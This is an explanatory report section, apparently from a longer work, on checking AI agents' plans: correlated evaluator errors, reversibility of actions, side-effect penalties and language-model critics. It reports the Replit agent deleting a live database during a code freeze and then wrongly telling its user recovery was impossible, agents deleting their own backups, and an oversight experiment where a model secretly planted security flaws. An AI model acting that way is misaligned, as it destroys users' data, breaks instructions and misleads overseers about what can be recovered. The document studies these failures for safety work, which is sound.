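Nobody seems to have published a method that survives every counterexample, though later work has tried several approaches. The forum index *eliciting latent knowledge* lists a 2022 proposal called mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag predictions that look normal but come from unusual internal calculations. A 2025 entry discusses obstacles to a related programme on estimating the probability of rare outputs. Other researchers have looked for signs of truth inside language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026)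 notes that such methods can pick up a prominent feature unrelated to truth, and that signals found on one task don't always carry over to another.

### What a second evaluator adds

A second forecast of the winning plan can remove the optimizer's curse if its errors are independent of those in the first. In the example with ten schedules, the winner's forecast averaged $2,180 above the average schedule, while an independent second forecast would average $1,090 above it, which is the winner's true advantage. But if the errors in the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the second forecast will average about $1,630 above it, and half of the exaggeration will remain.

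Language models' errors are often correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. No number of similar judges could bring it above about 2.6.

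When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have made the same mistake. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 independent votes when the task was to choose the better of two answers.

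*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. Instead of relying on a majority vote, an approver could investigate every objection, even if only one model raises it, but this would produce more false alarms.

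Suppose each of two evaluators misses 25 of 100 harmful migrations. If their misses are independent, the second evaluator catches about 19 of the 25 that the first missed. If the misses are as correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges, it catches about 11. That is still useful, but it leaves about 14 harmful migrations undetected instead of 6. The second evaluator could help even less if the planner revises its plan until both evaluators approve, because any flaws left in the final plan are ones that both missed.

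Agreement between evaluators also doesn't show that they are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error shifts the average score without causing disagreement, so a system that calls in a person only when evaluators disagree won't flag it.

Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or architecture. More accurate models also make more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that panels chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than other equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions.

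An evaluator that uses different evidence may add more than another model reading the same script. If both models fail to notice that the copied table is missing a rule, a sandbox run can still reveal it.

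## Reversibility and the value of being able to undo

On the night of the migration, the shop's engineer could repair the damage in a minute by restoring the lost rule. A week later, after a clerk has deleted a customer who had orders, the database will reject the rule until someone deals with the orders that no longer have a customer. By then the billing crash will also have delayed some customers' bills, which no change to the database can undo.

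Calling a plan "reversible" means little without saying which state the undo restores, who can carry it out, how much time, work or money it takes, and how long it stays possible. "Any administrator can restore the orders table to its state at midnight, in two hours, for the next 30 days" is specific enough for an approver to check.

### A sequence of actions that leads back

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define reversibility for planning problems in which every action has a known result. An action a is uniformly reversible if there is a reverse plan π, a sequence of actions, such that

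π(a(s)) = s

for every state s under consideration in which a is possible. The same reverse plan has to work from all of these states.

Suppose a clerk can remove an order's express delivery flag only if the order has one. Adding the flag back then always restores the original state. But if the clerk can add the flag whether or not the order already has it, removing it afterwards restores the original state only if the order started without it. Overwriting a value causes the same problem. After someone sets a price to $10, the new state doesn't show what the price was before, so undoing the change requires a record of the old price.

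Finding a reverse plan can be hard even when all the rules are known. Faber and colleagues note that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a reverse plan of reasonable length that works from every possible state, so no known method is fast in all cases.

Real actions also have uncertain results. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) builds on an earlier distinction between weak and strong reversibility. An action is weakly reversible if, whatever its result, there is some possible way back to the starting state. It is strongly reversible if some policy is sure to lead back eventually, assuming that an action repeated forever produces each of its possible results. The paper adds a limit, k, on the cost of getting back. Weak reversibility then requires the lowest-cost way back from each result to stay within k, while strong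 reversibility requires even the highest-cost way back to do so.

Their example is an AI agent that shops online. Returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Putting an item in the cart is strongly reversible for a cost of 1. To get back to a full cart after placing an order, the agent has to cancel the order, search again and add the item, which costs 3. If the item has already shipped, the agent has to return it instead of canceling, and the total is 12. However, the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, so the cost has no upper limit. If adding worked half the time, the average cost after shipping would be only 14, but the method doesn't use probabilities, so it can't give an approver this average.

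Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found a guaranteed undo with a limited cost for 383 actions and one with no cost limit for 506, nearly all of them in a single problem. They proved that 158 were irreversible, but their tests left 813 undecided, even though the rules of these problems are completely known.

### What an undo is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open, for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The main papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and one that Claude Henry published separately the same year.

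Suppose a plan gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 12 otherwise. The approver has three ways to go ahead:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no undo | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Pay 1 to find out first, then act only if the plan is good | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5.0 |
| Act now, and undo a bad result for a total loss of 2 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 | 5.2 |

An approver using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the plan because its net value, 1.2, is above zero. Approving it immediately would be a mistake if the approver could wait, since waiting is worth 3.8 more. Being able to undo the plan easily is worth slightly more than waiting, because the approver has to undo it only if it turns out badly.

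The comparison is sensitive to how reliably the undo works. If the undo fails with probability q, and the full loss of 12 then stands, acting now is worth 5.2 − 4q, so waiting is better once q exceeds 5%. The probability of failure may well be higher than that when an approver relies on a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. For a plan with uncertain benefit B that the approver can also refuse, it reduces to

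option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where E is the expected value. In the example this is 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8, before subtracting the cost of waiting. It can't be negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. Nor does it depend on a dislike of risk.

Waiting is valuable only if the approver learns something. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the original argument assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But delaying a migration by a week reveals nothing about billing unless someone spends part of that week reading the billing program's code. Sometimes the only way to learn is to act, which favours trying the plan on a small scale over waiting.

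Few studies have measured how much option value matters in practice. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes one on forests in Costa Rica, in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

### Learning what leads back

An agent can also estimate reversibility from experience. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to a 2017 method that learned how well an agent could reset its surroundings and to a 2021 method based on the order of events.

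*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) explains the 2021 method, which learns from recordings of an agent's behaviour how often one state comes before another. If two states appear in either order equally often, the score is 0.5 and the change between them is probably reversible. If a whole vase always comes before a broken one, the score for breaking it is close to 1, which indicates that the break cannot be undone.

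Their own method counts returns instead. After each action, it checks whether the agent gets back to the earlier state within K steps, then updates its estimate:

new Φ = (1 − α) × old Φ + α × y

Here y is 1 if the agent returned in time and 0 if it didn't, and α is a small number that sets how quickly the estimate changes. If the agent returns after nine in ten uses of an action, Φ settles near 0.9. The agent loses reward for actions with a low Φ. When a step looks much worse than expected, the program puts the agent back where it was.

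In a simple game about walking beside a cliff, this cut falls by more than 99.8%. But most of the benefit came from putting the agent back, which is easy in a game. The result is therefore better evidence for being able to undo actions than for predicting which actions can be undone.

Both methods depend on what the agent happens to do, so an agent that never tries to go back will make a reversible action look irreversible. The agent also has to take some irreversible actions to learn about them, so it should be trained in a simulator or a copy of the environment.

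### Penalties for closing off options

An action can cause harm by making other things impossible, and that harm can be hard to name. Researchers have therefore measured side effects by what an action rules out, without listing each effect. Relative reachability, proposed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, compares the states an agent can still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing. Suppose the shop's database has 100 possible states, all reachable if the agent does nothing. An action that puts 40 of them permanently out of reach gets a penalty of 0.4.

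Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces states with test goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its penalty as

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where Qᵢ(a) is the best score the agent could still achieve on test goal i after action a. The agent then maximises

reward − λ × penalty / scale

where λ sets how cautious it is, and the scale can be the sum of the scores after doing nothing.

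For the shop, the test goals might be matching every order to a customer and sending every bill. Suppose the attainable scores are 10 and 8 if nobody acts, and 6 and 4 after the migration. The penalty is 8 and the scale is 18, so the ratio is about 0.44. If the migration earns a reward of 3, it is worth doing when λ is 5, since 3 − 2.2 = 0.8. When λ is 10, the result is −1.4 and the agent does nothing. The penalty includes the damage to billing even if nobody mentions the foreign key, provided that the model used to calculate the scores includes billing's dependence on that key.

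Overman and Bayati adapt the method to language models. Separate models, called overseers, score each proposed action, and these scores replace the attainable ones. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a designated safe action. The system also adjusts λ after each decision:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes people will accept, the loss is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 5%, each bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and each good one lowers it by 0.015. One bad outcome therefore offsets 19 good ones, which keeps the rate of bad outcomes near 5% in the long run. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the safe action never does harm and the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

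In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, each patch with a different amount of effort. About half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten smaller models reviewed each patch, and the low-effort patch served as the safe action.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patch had the flaw | Problem solved |
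|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration worked, but the overseers added little. If the system had ignored them and picked the high-effort patch at random 9% of the time, and the low-effort patch otherwise, it would also have had a 5% flaw rate. It would have solved about 13.5% of the problems, only two or three fewer out of 300 than with the overseers. At the looser target, a similar random choice would have solved about 18.5%.

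The results were better in a text adventure game with ethical rules. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the agent earned about as much reward as it did without oversight.

The system corrects itself only after a bad outcome, so Overman and Bayati don't recommend relying on it for rare catastrophes. The penalty also now measures how differently the overseers rate an action, instead of which options the action closes off.

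### Five classes for agents' tools

Most approvers need a simpler answer, such as a label on each tool an agent can use. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the old state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
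| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without approval |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can provide this record, but it does not give anyone the authority to restore the state.

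Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The protocol already has labels for whether a tool only reads data or might destroy something, but none for whether an action is compensable. The researchers could compare these labels with their own classes for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 of these tools, and for 61 the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval.

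Their own classes are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools and agreed with the draft class for 75, mostly choosing a more serious class when he disagreed. He approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had suggested them, so this isn't an independent check. Disagreement was worst among the 31 tools drafted as restorable, where it matters most for automatic approval. Only one kept that class, and five moved to irreversible.

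One tool, labeled restorable in a draft classification, saves a set of changes in Git, a program that records successive versions of files. The documented undo usually worked, but if the user was in the middle of merging two versions, it restored the files without restoring Git's record that a merge was under way. The tool is therefore restorable only under certain conditions, which a single label can't express.

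An approver can often improve a plan's class by changing the plan. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that even a better planner can't remove the losses from an irreversible step once an agent has taken it, so designers should add ways to undo actions and postpone those that can't be undone. For example, the migration script could rename the old orders table now and delete it a month later.

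### Backups that erase later work

Restoring the old state can be the wrong aim. If the shop restores last night's backup, it recovers the lost rule but loses today's orders.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A rule that restores a file only if it hasn't changed since the agent's edit kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

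They found the same problem in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created restored the database to exactly its earlier state, but also destroyed a row that someone else had since added. This undo satisfies the equation π(a(s)) = s, which is a suitable target only if nobody else acts in the meantime. When other people do act, a better target is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. Forecasting the plan's effects should already have involved a comparison with that state.

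### Disclosure

Restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure, because people still know what they have read. If an agent emails the customer list to a supplier by mistake, deleting the message restores the mailbox but doesn't make the list secret again. Under a definition of reversibility that counts only the contents of the mailbox, the email would be wrongly classed as reversible.

Researchers don't agree on how to classify messages. Zhai and colleagues treat an email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible. A correction works well for a wrong meeting time but does very little once a customer's medical details have been disclosed, so the classification has to depend on the message's content as well as the tool.

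Actions that seem only to read can still disclose information, since a request for a web page can carry private data in its address. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's system treats every outgoing request as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded attacks on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 cases where the researchers could identify one. A simpler rule that requires approval before every change would have paused it in 18, and the other 11 were covered only because the system treats web visits as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, so classifying actions by reversibility didn't reduce interruptions.

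*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, distinguishes between undoing a change to an agent's memory, a half-finished task and an effect on the outside world. It finds that systems rarely support the last of these, and that most don't record which actions a bad piece of information led to, so nobody knows what needs undoing.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. As Fortune (2025) reported, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when it had instructions to change nothing.

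The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback worked. The Stack noted that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback would cover database changes.

The agent was too pessimistic, which could have led Lemkin to abandon data that still existed. An agent that wrongly promised a working undo before acting could do more damage, because an approver might accept a dangerous plan. The remedy in either case is to check sources other than the agent. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) recommends using logs, backups and the state of the database, instead of the agent's account, to establish what is recoverable. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode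 in which the agent can only plan.

An undo mechanism is poor protection against an agent's mistakes if the agent can destroy it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two similar cases from 2026. One agent deleted a company's database along with its automatic snapshots, and another deleted a storage volume that held both the database and its backups. Both companies got their data back because the hosting provider had copies that the agent couldn't reach.

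Kaya and colleagues also measured how much damage remains after an attempt at recovery. They gave six small language models risky tasks on nine database systems with standard settings. The models permanently lost protected records in 15% of trials with MySQL and SQLite, but in none of the 432 trials with Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. The comparison is rough, because more than half of the losses affected only a backup copy of the orders, and the test setup had cleared a log that MySQL might otherwise have used for recovery. Loss rates varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%. In at least a fifth of the trials with damage, the model left no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns.

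In a separate test, Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four systems with the minimum backups that the vendors recommend. Restoring from the backups recovered every protected record, but on two systems an administrator account that the mistake had created survived the restore. An intruder with that account's password could still have got in.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

Caution about irreversible actions usually favours waiting, but waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives climate policy as an example. Postponing emissions controls avoids spending that can't be recovered, but the warming it allows is also irreversible. On Macquarie Island, the cats would have killed more seabirds with each year their removal was delayed.

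Side-effect penalties can work badly when doing nothing would cause a loss, because they compare each action with inaction. Suppose the disk that holds the shop's orders is failing, and an agent proposes copying them to a new one. If nobody acts, the attainable score for matching orders to customers falls to 0, while copying keeps it at 10. Attainable utility preservation counts changes in either direction, so it penalises copying by 10 and inaction by 0. Relative reachability counts only lost options and would not penalise copying. Overman and Bayati's guarantee doesn't cover this case if the safe action is to do nothing, because doing nothing loses the orders.

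An option value calculation can include the harm from waiting if someone estimates that harm. In the earlier example without an undo, waiting was worth 5.0 and acting at once was worth 1.2. Suppose waiting also brings a risk of permanently losing 20, which acting now would prevent. Waiting is still better if that risk is below 19%. Above 19%, the approver should act without the extra information.

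## Language-model critics of plans

A critic can identify a specific flaw in the shop's migration, which a forecast of a 30% chance of an outage doesn't do. For example, the critic might write that the new orders table has no foreign key, so deleting a customer would leave orders without an owner. An engineer can check this in a minute by listing the table's constraints or deleting a customer in the sandbox, and if it's true, the engineer knows what to repair.

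In self-critique, the language model that wrote a plan looks for flaws in it. A different model can review the plan instead, although different models often make the same mistakes. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them.

### Helping people find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they hid in each one. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% when shown eight critiques from a model. The writers judged about the same share of the reviewers' criticisms valid in both cases, 73% without the critiques and 71% with them.

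The models could also detect flaws that they could not describe. Using a model's own quality scores to choose the better of two summaries gave better results than using its critiques, and this gap remained in larger models. An approver therefore has reason to investigate a plan with a high risk score even when the model's critique identifies no specific flaw.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to look for bugs in code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of them than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

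CriticGPT also reviewed answers that one person had already rated flawless. When it raised an objection, a second person read it and agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a substantial problem. Without critiques, second reviewers marked such answers down 6% of the time. The critic was useful, but about three-quarters of its objections were wrong or minor.

The code in these tests was usually short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program, like the flaw in the migration.

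### GPT-4 as a judge of its own plans

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for stacking blocks, judge them and revise them until it approved one or had tried 15 times. It solved 40 of 100 problems on the first attempt, 55 with self-critique, and 88 when the feedback came instead from VAL, a program that checks plans exactly against written rules. In the self-critique runs, 45 final plans were wrong, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of them.

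That last figure makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because the process stopped whenever GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the wrong plans left at the end were ones it had approved. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) later tested GPT-4 on 500 block-stacking plans and found that it approved 19% of the wrong ones. Even 19% is high when a planner keeps revising. Suppose a problem is so hard that every draft is wrong, and the critic has an independent 19% chance of approving each one. The chance that it approves a wrong plan within 15 drafts is over 95%.

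The later paper also tested other puzzles, with 100 problems of each kind:

| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Feedback from an exact checker | 25 attempts, exact checker, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Colour a graph | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Stack blocks | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Stack blocks, with misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

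Self-critique made three of the four results worse, partly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions.

In the last column, GPT-4 received no criticism and tried again until it ran out of attempts or a sound checker, one that never approves a plan that breaks its rules, accepted an answer. This worked about as well as detailed feedback, or better, on every puzzle except ordinary block stacking. Extra attempts can only help when the checker is sound, but each one gives an unreliable critic another chance to approve a bad plan.

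A checker is sound only for the rules it contains. A program that compares the database's rules before and after the migration would always find the missing key, but one that only counts the copied rows would approve the script. Stechly and colleagues expect real applications to need many partial critics, each judging a plan by the criteria it can check.

### What made self-critique work

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Self-critique raised its accuracy on block-stacking problems from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with an exact checker. They prompted the model to go through the plan one action at a time, checking whether the action's conditions held and writing down the resulting state. A majority vote of five critiques decided whether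 to accept the plan.

Telling the model how to check a plan improved accuracy more than just asking it to criticize the plan. On problems with up to seven blocks, detailed instructions and a copy of the rules raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Only asking the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason about it raised accuracy to 57.5%. Most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that the model approved.

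These puzzles have complete written rules, which the shop's migration lacks.

Critics have helped less when agents plan and act one step at a time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against hidden formal rules. The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a full plan first, but only 40% when it acted step by step. Adding a critic to the step-by-step agent didn't improve its results. Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of their attempts. The models included the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current ones may do better.

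### Experiment plans and long agent plans

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics can find flaws in plans for machine learning experiments before anyone runs them. They took experiments from published papers and made a second version of each plan with one serious flaw, such as changing two things at once so that nobody could tell which caused the result. The typical edit changed 2% of a plan of about 1,050 words. They gave a model both versions and asked it to choose the sounder one, then repeated the test with the order reversed.

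Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would score 25%. The older Opus 4.6 did so for only 43% of pairs, though it was right 66% of the time when each order was counted separately. The researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy, which lowers the scores. Human reviewers judged only about 86% of the pairs valid, so even an ideal critic would score below 100%.

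The models sometimes preferred a flawed plan because it was more specific or followed common practice. In one case, a model noticed that the flawed plan leaked information but preferred it because it disclosed the leak. An AI planner could therefore win approval for a bad plan by describing it in detail.

Long plans are harder to check. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) tested a critic that judged each step proposed by a computer-use agent, and the critic agreed with human experts on 88.7% of 200 steps. If its errors were independent, it would judge every step of a 20-step plan correctly about 9% of the time. *VReAct* (2026) suggests using a stronger model for the critic than for the agent. This adds little cost because the critic runs once or twice for each part of a task, while the agent runs seven to thirteen times.

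Long plans are also difficult for exact checkers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that current verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software tasks can take more than 100 and research tasks more than 500. It suggests using exact checks only for the dangerous parts of a plan, such as deleting files or moving money.

Models also have a theoretical limit on what they can learn to check. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that transformers can learn to check plans longer than those they trained on if actions only make facts true, and for many classical puzzles. But they are not expected to learn this for plans in general, or when an action's effect depends on the situation. For example, deleting a customer has such an effect if the database then deletes any orders the customer has.

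### Planted flaws and natural ones

Measuring a critic's recall requires knowing how many flaws the plan contains. Nobody knows this for an ordinary plan, so researchers plant known flaws in the plans they use for testing.

Planted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review short computer chip designs. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 natural bugs, most of them made by other models, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is in code generated to look right.

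The difference was larger for a system that answers questions by querying a database. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports that checks that relied on a language model stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the system's overall score stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system itself produced. The score also stopped a third to two-fifths of the correct answers in the planting test, so it may barely have distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

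Planted flaws can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Contractors in the CriticGPT study were told to plant bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries, whereas a person had already caught the study's natural bugs. Difficulty also depends on the kind of flaw. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 misstated rules or formulas in engineering solutions, and each of four model judges marked at most about a third of them as errors.

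A careless test can give away the flaws it asks a detector to find. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes an early version of a test that planted flaws by adding sentences that named them. The detector searched for the same phrases and found every flaw. The researchers then switched to removing supporting evidence or rewriting sections. A fair test for migrations would include scripts that omit a rule without any command to drop it.

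### Objections to sound plans

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented or trivial claims. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone but made fewer false claims, because they often deleted its weaker comments.

False alarms were the main problem in Mahmud's study. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed the bug in 59 of 1,368 reviews of flawed designs, but rejected the design in 325 of 1,368 reviews of correct ones. They misapplied rules of the programming language or invented requirements. At these rates, a critic of the shop's 1,000 migrations would flag 19 of the 20 harmful ones, along with 233 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the two best reviewers, would also flag 19 harmful ones but only about 18 harmless ones.

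Some models did better when they explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. With this change and an instruction to trace the design step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. The same instruction didn't help when the verdict came first. In 15 reviews, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the design and reached the opposite conclusion. A majority vote of five answers from the same model didn't help either, because the five usually agreed.

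Most models also identified the correct design more reliably when they saw it beside the faulty one. An approver usually has only one plan, so critics may do worse in practice than they did in *Tampered ML*.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate about the migration, one model might argue that it is safe and another that it will break billing. The judge has to recognise the better argument but doesn't have to find the flaw, so debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

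*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall could be due to chance.

Judges may be more accurate when models try to resolve their disagreement together than when they argue to win. This was the result in 10 of 12 comparisons in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games at a given gap in ability, but all four became less successful as the system under review grew stronger.

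These experiments used questions with known answers. A debate about a plan may have to settle facts that neither side can see.

### What sways a reviewer

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions and told them that GPT-4 was usually right. Those who first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An approver who trusts the planner could therefore benefit from reading a case against each plan, but might also reject some good plans.

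AI reviewers can also have the opposite bias and reject correct work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. They varied the accompanying trace, an account of the steps the recommending system claimed to have taken, such as "I verified the budget." With long traces full of such claims, the models still caught at least 99% of the planted errors, but some rejected more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model's false alarm rate rose from 58% without a trace to 96% with the most elaborate one.

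About 60% of the false alarms included a complaint that it was hard to tell which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Labelling the evidence removed that complaint and many, but not all, of the false alarms. The two frontier models, both from Anthropic, were barely affected. Evidence of each error was on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a reassuring trace would have when the flaw is hidden.

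Reviewers also get worse when they have to judge too many things at once. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether an attempt to reproduce a research paper met 116 criteria. They measured its agreement with experts by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.604 when the model judged all the criteria together and 0.789 when separate runs each judged a small group. Giving the single run the combined budget of the separate runs didn't help (kappa was 0.598).

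The questions were split across runs, but each run still received the whole submission. Splitting helped little when the questions were few or easy to answer by direct reading. For a long migration plan, an approver could ask about locks, lost rules and dependent programs in separate runs, giving each run the complete script.

### Is checking easier than planning?

Saunders and colleagues argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, which is a reason to expect critics to keep up with planners. For example, finding a way to colour a large graph can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking once at each link to see that its two ends have different colours.

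The argument assumes that a plan must meet a known list of requirements, and that the critic has the facts it needs and checks them correctly. GPT-4 had all the facts about the graphs but still rejected almost every correct colouring. A critic given only the migration script lacks the facts about billing.

The assumption of a known list fails for side effects because nobody can list everything a plan must not disturb. Finding one serious flaw is enough to reject a plan, but finding none doesn't show that the plan is safe. If 20 kinds of action could follow the migration, for example, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions. One sequence that crashes billing proves the plan is flawed, but proving it safe for even five actions means showing that none of these sequences causes serious harm.

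Checking a plan can be hard even with a complete list of its requirements. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a conference organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule. If at least one of J requirements is broken, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a problem. With 50 requirements and one conflict, it takes 149 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, about three times as many as checking every requirement once. But if the organiser checks all 50, wrongly fails 1% of sound requirements and rejects the schedule after any failure, a perfect schedule has about a 40% chance of being rejected.

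Some plans are easier to make than to check. An AI system can propose a $5 delivery charge in a second, and a critic can quickly object that some customers will leave, but finding out how many may take a months-long trial.

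## Red teams and course-of-action wargames

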